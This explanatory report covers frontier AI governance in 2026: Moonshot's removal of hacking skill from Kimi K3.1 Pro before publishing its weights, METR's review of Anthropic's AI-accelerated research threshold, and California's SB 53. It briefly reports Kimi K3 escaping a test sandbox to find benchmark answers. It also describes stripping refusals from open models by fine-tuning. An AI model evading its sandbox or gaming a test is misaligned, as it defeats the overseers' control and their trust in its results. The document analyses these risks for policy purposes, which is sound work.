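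## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing a capability before publishing the weights

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5, because neither company publishes its models' weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, does publish its weights. On 23 October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse of the published version. That version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

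### What a developer gives up

Most of the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra run on the developers' servers. Classifiers scan conversations, monitors stop suspicious tasks, and staff can ban an account. People who download a model's weights can run it on their own computers without these safeguards. When researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. Moonshot can't apply a fix like this to copies it doesn't control.

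The lack of monitors also matters for harm that no user intends. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Trained refusals come with the weights, but they are easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Others had already put "uncensored" versions of many open models online.

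A developer that publishes a model's weights can control little except what the model is able to do, and has to get that right before release. If people later find ways to get more capability out of the model, the developer can't respond as the developer of a closed model could. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

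K3.1 Pro's size makes misuse somewhat harder. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which could add filters. A well-funded criminal group could avoid those filters by renting the hardware to run the model itself. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, with two commercial conditions for large businesses.

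### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage of training that develops particular skills. Much of it was reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks. The model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws as the amount of this training increased.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data for *mid-training*, a stage between the first broad training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is a fair description of the text, which happened to be in a large collection, but a less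 fair one of the security tasks, since the model was rewarded for solving them.

The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run code of the model's choosing. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin also gives Moonshot's score for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash:

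| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, although the test could have been larger. If there were 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be luck, but the rise from 7 tasks to 17 would be hard to explain by luck.

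An attacker could also make up much of the difference by retrying. If every task were equally hard, a model that solves 81% of tasks within three attempts would solve more than 90.5% within five. Because tasks vary in difficulty, catching up would take longer in practice, but someone with their own copy can keep trying without anyone noticing.

Publication at least lets outsiders check such figures. NIST, the US government's standards institute, had tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, but it had results from only one 41-task benchmark, and its estimate was less certain than those for other models.

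### Who decided, and when

Neither Maier nor The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* identifies who at Moonshot decided to remove the material or to publish the weights. The company announced the publication deadline with the model, so it had apparently decided to publish the weights by then. For 12 days, K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own services, and the company could still have withheld the weights.

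Moonshot therefore planned to publish the weights and treated the model's level of hacking skill as a choice. Open release is part of its business. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can still earn money by selling subscriptions and access to models whose weights it has given away.

The Chinese government may also have influenced the decision. A week before the announcement, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The proposal was still a draft, open for public comment.

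### Why so much of the skill remained

K3.1 Pro gained about 48 percentage points over Kimi K3 without the security material and about 57 with it. Either the filters missed a lot, or most of the skill came from learning to program.

The second explanation is plausible, because writing an exploit is a kind of programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, form and test a theory about how it behaves, and keep going when it fails. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking for general reasons. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. A developer that trains these weaknesses out of a coding model will probably also produce a better hacker, however it handles security data. To remove much more of the skill, Moonshot might have had to give up some of the coding ability it was advertising.

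In April 2026, Anthropic made a limited attempt to reduce hacking skill in Claude Opus 4.7. This mattered less than Moonshot's attempt because Anthropic could use classifiers to restrict the use of whatever skill remained.

Removal may work better for biology, where an attacker depends more on specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering the data for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, gives open models safeguards that resist tampering. An attacker only has to change the behaviour of a model trained to refuse, because it still contains the dangerous knowledge, but has to find any material the model never learned and train the model on it. Moonshot removed the capability after pretraining, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever it had learned about security during it.

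OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After training that removed their refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. But halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, because the remaining half may still cover most of the same facts.

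### Would the skill come back?

Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the model it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, to search the web more effectively and to answer specialist questions. They also had another model insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. The model improved substantially, mainly because it stopped refusing and could browse, but it remained worse than human experts at correcting protocols. It beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point.

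They trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 puzzles from security competitions, with little effect. Without hints, it failed every attack on a simulated network. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Fourteen months later, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks in three attempts each. The tests are different, but open models had clearly become much better at hacking.

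OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded, after reviewing the work, that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that some other open model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not given those other models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated them.

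Moonshot measured how much skill K3.1 Pro had after the removal, while OpenAI measured how much an attacker could add to gpt-oss. To measure the same thing for K3.1 Pro, testers would have to retrain the published version on hacking tasks and record how much training it needs to reach 90.5%. Neither Maier nor The Indian Express mentions such a test. Hacking practice had disappointing results for gpt-oss, but it might work better on K3.1 Pro, which is a much stronger model. OpenAI's filters had also focused on biology, so gpt-oss had no deliberately removed hacking skill to restore.

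### Meta's conditions for open release

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes retraining into account in decisions about releasing a model. It covers several kinds of deployment, from internal use to closed and open release, and Meta tests a model according to the kind it plans. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it trains the model in dangerous areas to estimate how capable it could become. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model. A model could therefore be safe enough to sell access to but too dangerous to publish.

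At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate each model's risk before safeguards are applied. If deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, the rating is High, and Meta can deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer must approve the deployment. When Meta opens a previously closed model, it must also update the public report on that model's risks.

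One example of a High result in hacking is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Kimi K3.1 Pro can exploit flaws in the Linux kernel, so Meta might well have rated it High. The safeguards would then have had to survive retraining, which ordinary refusals do not. Under the framework, Meta could release the weights of such a model only if it removed enough of the skill or found another durable protection.

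Meta and Moonshot also measure danger against different baselines. Meta asks whether a catastrophe would be possible with existing tools but without general-purpose AI, while Moonshot compares its model with other AI models. When Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, The Indian Express reported. That standard allows a very dangerous model to be released once someone else has a more dangerous one.

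### Is the same skill available elsewhere?

Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The comparison does not account for the safeguards on the public versions of those models, and an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses.

The comparison with DeepSeek is more persuasive. If V4.1-Flash is slightly better than K3.1 Pro at writing exploits, and anyone can already run it without safeguards, then K3.1 Pro adds little risk. The removal may be the reason, since the unfiltered version scored above DeepSeek's model and the published one below it. Open models have also done well in other tests. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that, in tests by the firm Vals, a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks in two simulated attacks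 on company networks. OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only approved partners can use, completed 81%.

But DeepSeek could make the same argument about Kimi next time. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of open releases, each a small advance, could bring open models to High or Critical levels. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Moonshot's comparison with closed models sets no limit on absolute risk. If trailing closed models by three months were enough to justify release, then from December 2026 Moonshot could publish a model slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. The UK institute has estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

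### Do open models help defenders more?

Moonshot also argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. An organisation that can afford the hardware can run the model without waiting for an invitation, as it had to with Claude Mythos Preview, or sending its code to another company. Open models are also cheap. In the Vals tests, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The head of Vals thinks the lower cost gives defenders a strong reason to choose open models.

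Attackers benefit from the same prices, and they need only one unfixed flaw. The argument about old software also counts against open models, because software that rarely gets a security review often has nobody available to fix it. Open models probably help most in organisations that maintain their own code and have staff who can act on what the models find.

The removal also makes K3.1 Pro somewhat less useful to those defenders, who sometimes need working exploits. Moonshot could have offered the 90.5% version to vetted security teams on its own servers and published only the weights of the weaker one. Those teams would have had the stronger model, and Moonshot could have cut off their access if someone misused it.

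## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research: a capability used inside the company

The hacking skill left in Kimi K3.1 Pro mattered because Moonshot was about to give the model to everyone. But the ability to speed up AI research is most useful to the companies that build AI, and they can use it fully without releasing anything, so vetting customers and filtering their requests does little to limit it. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy.

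The threshold covers fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples, but for now it assesses only AI research. Progress in AI is easier to measure, and very fast progress could bring all the other dangerous capabilities much sooner. It would also leave developers less time to test each model and prepare safeguards before the next one arrived.

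### Two ways to meet the threshold

One way Anthropic's models could meet the threshold is by being able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further if it continues.

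Anthropic reworded this threshold on 2 April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July change settled a question that had come up in discussion, which was whether AI meets the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in research. For example, good ideas might become so scarce that progress would halve without AI, while AI doubles what is left. The company would then improve its models as fast as before, although half of its progress would depend on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

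### What doubling the rate of progress means

In the policy's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9 = 81 and not 18. In general, a year at $r$ times the normal rate gives a scale-up of

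$$9^{r}.$$

A company whose computing power triples in a year, the usual pace, would have to triple the speed of its algorithmic progress to double its progress overall. To reach the 81-fold gain that doubling requires, its algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year (81/3), which is three ordinary years of improvement.

Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar than doubling the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic explicitly distinguishes the two. Suppose an experiment takes 24 days, 12 of them spent on human work and 12 waiting for computers. An assistant that makes people twelve times faster cuts the human work to one day, but the experiment still takes 13 days, so the team can run experiments only 1.85 times as fast. If the best ideas have already been tried, the team's models will speed up their rate of improvement by less than that.

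### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its April system card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, which it was offering only to selected partners, did not cross the threshold. But the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend in the score Anthropic uses to track its models, which combines many benchmarks. That score had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line. One such jump could mean that progress had permanently sped up, or that a single model had turned out unusually well.

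In an outside review in May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing of the questions, and people's poor record at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of the research itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

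Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August and described the company's position as of 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the scale on the company's best tests. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

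The company was less definite in a fuller, unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version's central estimate as just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in that version that a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the unpublished figures that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

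"Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically accurate for 1.97, but a reader may imagine something like 1.5 and can't tell how close the company was to its own threshold. METR suggested "roughly two" instead and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

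That criticism was more about how Anthropic reported the speed-up than how dangerous its models were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

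### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

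METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its benchmark analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score designed by Epoch AI. The result depends considerably on how one does the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
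|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks were relative to one another, it got the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The METR team was also not unanimous on the overall figure.

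Much of the evidence for acceleration came from models the public had never used, so an outsider who judged Anthropic by its products would have missed it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of released models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the old rate of progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs Anthropic completed between July and October. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

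METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. Others described trying many more ideas because AI needed less time to set up experiments that used to take someone a day or two.

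Staff also estimated, in informal polls answered with emoji reactions, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these polls little weight. The 24-day experiment shows that even if the figure were accurate, the company could still be improving its models only twice as fast.

### Does twice as fast mean the threshold was met?

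After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The policy's comparison with progress *without AI* makes this less clear. Suppose progress is now at twice the historical rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be at 1.2 times the historical rate, because hiring and other changes would have sped it up a little anyway. Twice the historical rate is only 1.67 times that. If $x$ is the current rate compared with the historical one, AI has doubled the pace when

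$$\frac{x}{1 + 0.2\,(x-1)} = 2,$$

which gives an $x$ of about 2.7. This is above METR's central estimate but within the range that would not have surprised it. The 80% is itself a guess, so the calculation cannot settle the matter, but it shows how someone could accept METR's estimate and still doubt that Anthropic had met the threshold.

The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to accelerate. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

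METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on open-ended work. Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were in practice.

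### Two statements in two days

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The next day, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold.

Zinner explains why both statements can be true. The system card covered a single released model, while the prospectus covered the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the acceleration test applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling.

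Allowing a forecast makes sense because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when a company developed the model, which may have been months earlier. A company that waits for a clear trend will have trained more models by the time it sees one. Anthropic warned in its first prospectus, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had failed to notice one in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

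A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, though. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The 10 November amendment also removed an earlier sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

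The prospectus is an odd place to learn that a company has met a safety threshold. It is written for people deciding whether to buy shares, so it describes accelerating research as both an opportunity and a risk to the business. However, anyone could compare its dated versions, and the revisions showed changes in Anthropic's position within two weeks, whereas risk reports appear only every three to six months.

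### What Anthropic withheld

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, which METR wrote omitted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a few cases, Anthropic had considered information too sensitive to share with METR at all.

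The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic based its 10 November determination partly on its expectations of future models, so the public cannot examine some of the evidence most relevant to that decision. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

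This is a stronger argument for hiding techniques than for hiding forecasts. A competitor could learn a lot from a description of which training methods had improved most, and less from a statement that Anthropic expects, say, a 2.5-fold speed-up by spring, although such a figure might still encourage it to invest more. As an alternative to both publication and secrecy, Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, so that lawmakers could examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

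Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and for other reasons it does not list. The company must disclose each redaction in a public risk report and aims to justify it briefly. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

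Reviewers must have expertise in dangerous capabilities, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and be approved by the Trust. They receive the report with only the redactions needed for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on its evidence, its reasoning and whether its redactions were justified. They may criticise the company but not reveal confidential information, so a reviewer can tell the public that Anthropic redacted something important but often can't say what it was.

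### Who sees what

| Group | What Anthropic's policy gives them |
|---|---|
| Public | Risk reports with redactions, and any outside reviewer's published comments |
| All staff with regular clearance | Risk reports with minimal redactions |
| At least 200 employees | Complete risk reports |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Draft reports and internal criticism, before they decide whether to approve them |
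| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The reports, the decisions and the internal criticism, usually after approval |
| Outside reviewers | Reports with only legally necessary redactions, sometimes divided among several reviewers |

Investors receive no special access under the policy. They had the prospectus, which anyone could read, and the same public reports as everyone else.

Until July, Anthropic planned to give the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed access because the company was growing and some evidence had become too sensitive to share so widely. The 200 or more employees who still see everything are an important check, since they can object if they think the public version is misleading. Anthropic has promised to let staff report possible violations anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop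 them from raising safety concerns. But an employee who disagrees with a forecast cannot publish the redacted evidence to show that it is wrong.

The Trust receives regular briefings on training and test results. Since April, it has been able to request an outside review itself, even if no one has classified a model as highly capable.

### What meeting the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy sets out what the company will do at this point, whatever its competitors do:

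- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles;
- systematically assess its models' behaviour, partly by studying their internal workings;
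- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme together;
- publish its progress and findings in risk reports, with review by at least one outside party.

Most of these measures concern what Anthropic can see, which suits this capability because the company's staff may no longer understand everything that goes into a new model when AI does more of the research. Anthropic has warned investors of this risk. But logs help only if someone can interpret them, and Anthropic plans to use AI for much of that work too. If the models doing the research shared a flaw with the models checking it, both could miss a problem.

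Anthropic recommends considerably more for the whole industry than it promises to do on its own. It says a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither its own staff nor even top-tier states could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. The safeguards should constrain everyone at the company, including the chief executive.

The way Anthropic met the threshold also leaves some obligations uncertain. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Both the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted reports and the commitments to delay that depend on competitors use this definition. Anthropic has determined that the company met the threshold through its expected progress but says that Mythos 5.2 did not, so Anthropic could argue that no existing model is highly capable. The plan for the threshold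 promises outside review but doesn't set a date.

The reporting deadline is also unclear. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. If the 10 November determination counted, the deadline would be 10 December. But it may not count, because it was about future models and the company's overall progress. In that case, the regular schedule would allow the next risk report to appear as late as mid-February.

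By early December, Anthropic had started some of the planned work. It had launched its security research projects in the spring, and in September it promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to what employees have. In November, McCandlish promised a report on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood under its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Amodei had also postponed training the next model, although the policy did not require this.

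### Should Anthropic be doing this at all?

Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, promoted a public statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's executives of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while boasting to investors that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". Anthony Aguirre, its president, wanted the company to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and press for laws making competitors stop too.

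The institute also accused Anthropic of removing important tripwires from its policy, which is partly right. In 2025 the policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration, each with required safeguards. The lower threshold is gone, and Anthropic now says only that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier ones. A lower threshold would have been useful in 2026, when the company was close to the higher one for months, unsure whether it had crossed it.

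The institute's description of the danger goes further than METR's evidence. It warned about AI that improves itself or builds its successors autonomously, whereas METR heard that Anthropic's research was advancing mainly because AI assisted people. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The institute also quoted Anthropic's earlier statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although by then the company had declared in an amended prospectus that it had done so.

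Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He proposed that the whole industry slow down, but the only part of the proposal Anthropic promised to carry out alone was giving outside evaluators access, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that using AI in its research could make its models advance faster than its safety measures.

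Anthropic describes automated research as something it has to do to compete, and also asks for a collective decision to slow it down. The argument that others will do it anyway works differently here than it does for selling a dangerous model. If a developer withdraws a product, dangerous users may switch to a rival with weaker safeguards. If Anthropic made its researchers use AI less, their work would not move to OpenAI, at least until staff or customers left. Anthropic's case for automating research therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at or near the front of AI development.

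## What the law requires developers to disclose, and who can stop a release

Anthropic decided for itself how much to publish about its accelerating research, but the law also required it to disclose some information. The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models began to apply in August 2025, California's followed on 1 January 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

A government can have three powers over a dangerous model: to demand information about it, to punish its developer for breaking a promise or making a false statement, and to forbid or withdraw the model. The two American states gave themselves only the first two.

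| Authority | Demand information | Punish broken promises or false statements | Forbid or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act | Yes, apparently not yet used |
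| US federal government | By agreement | No law specific to frontier models | Only through laws made for other purposes, used in June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | No |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* compares it with SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required extensive testing before launch and a way to shut models down, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose how to manage risk but requires them to explain their methods.

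A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it secures its weights and how it decides whether to release a model. By the day it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security.

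California law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or seriously injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a risk can be catastrophic under California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

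SB 53 also covers models used only inside the company. The published framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists sharing risk assessments as one of the main duties. The developer sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

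Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers do not have to report the discovery that a model could cause a catastrophe as an incident.

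The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or report, for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than experts thought OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

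Penalising a company for breaking its framework makes its voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily violate SB 53. The law's ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid because it isn't limited to one document, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

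In 2026, California passed two more laws on independent audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for auditing whether AI systems comply with state law, and a registry of auditors with standards for their independence. Auditors could make false statements easier to detect, but the article doesn't mention whether they can stop a release.

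### The ban that New York dropped

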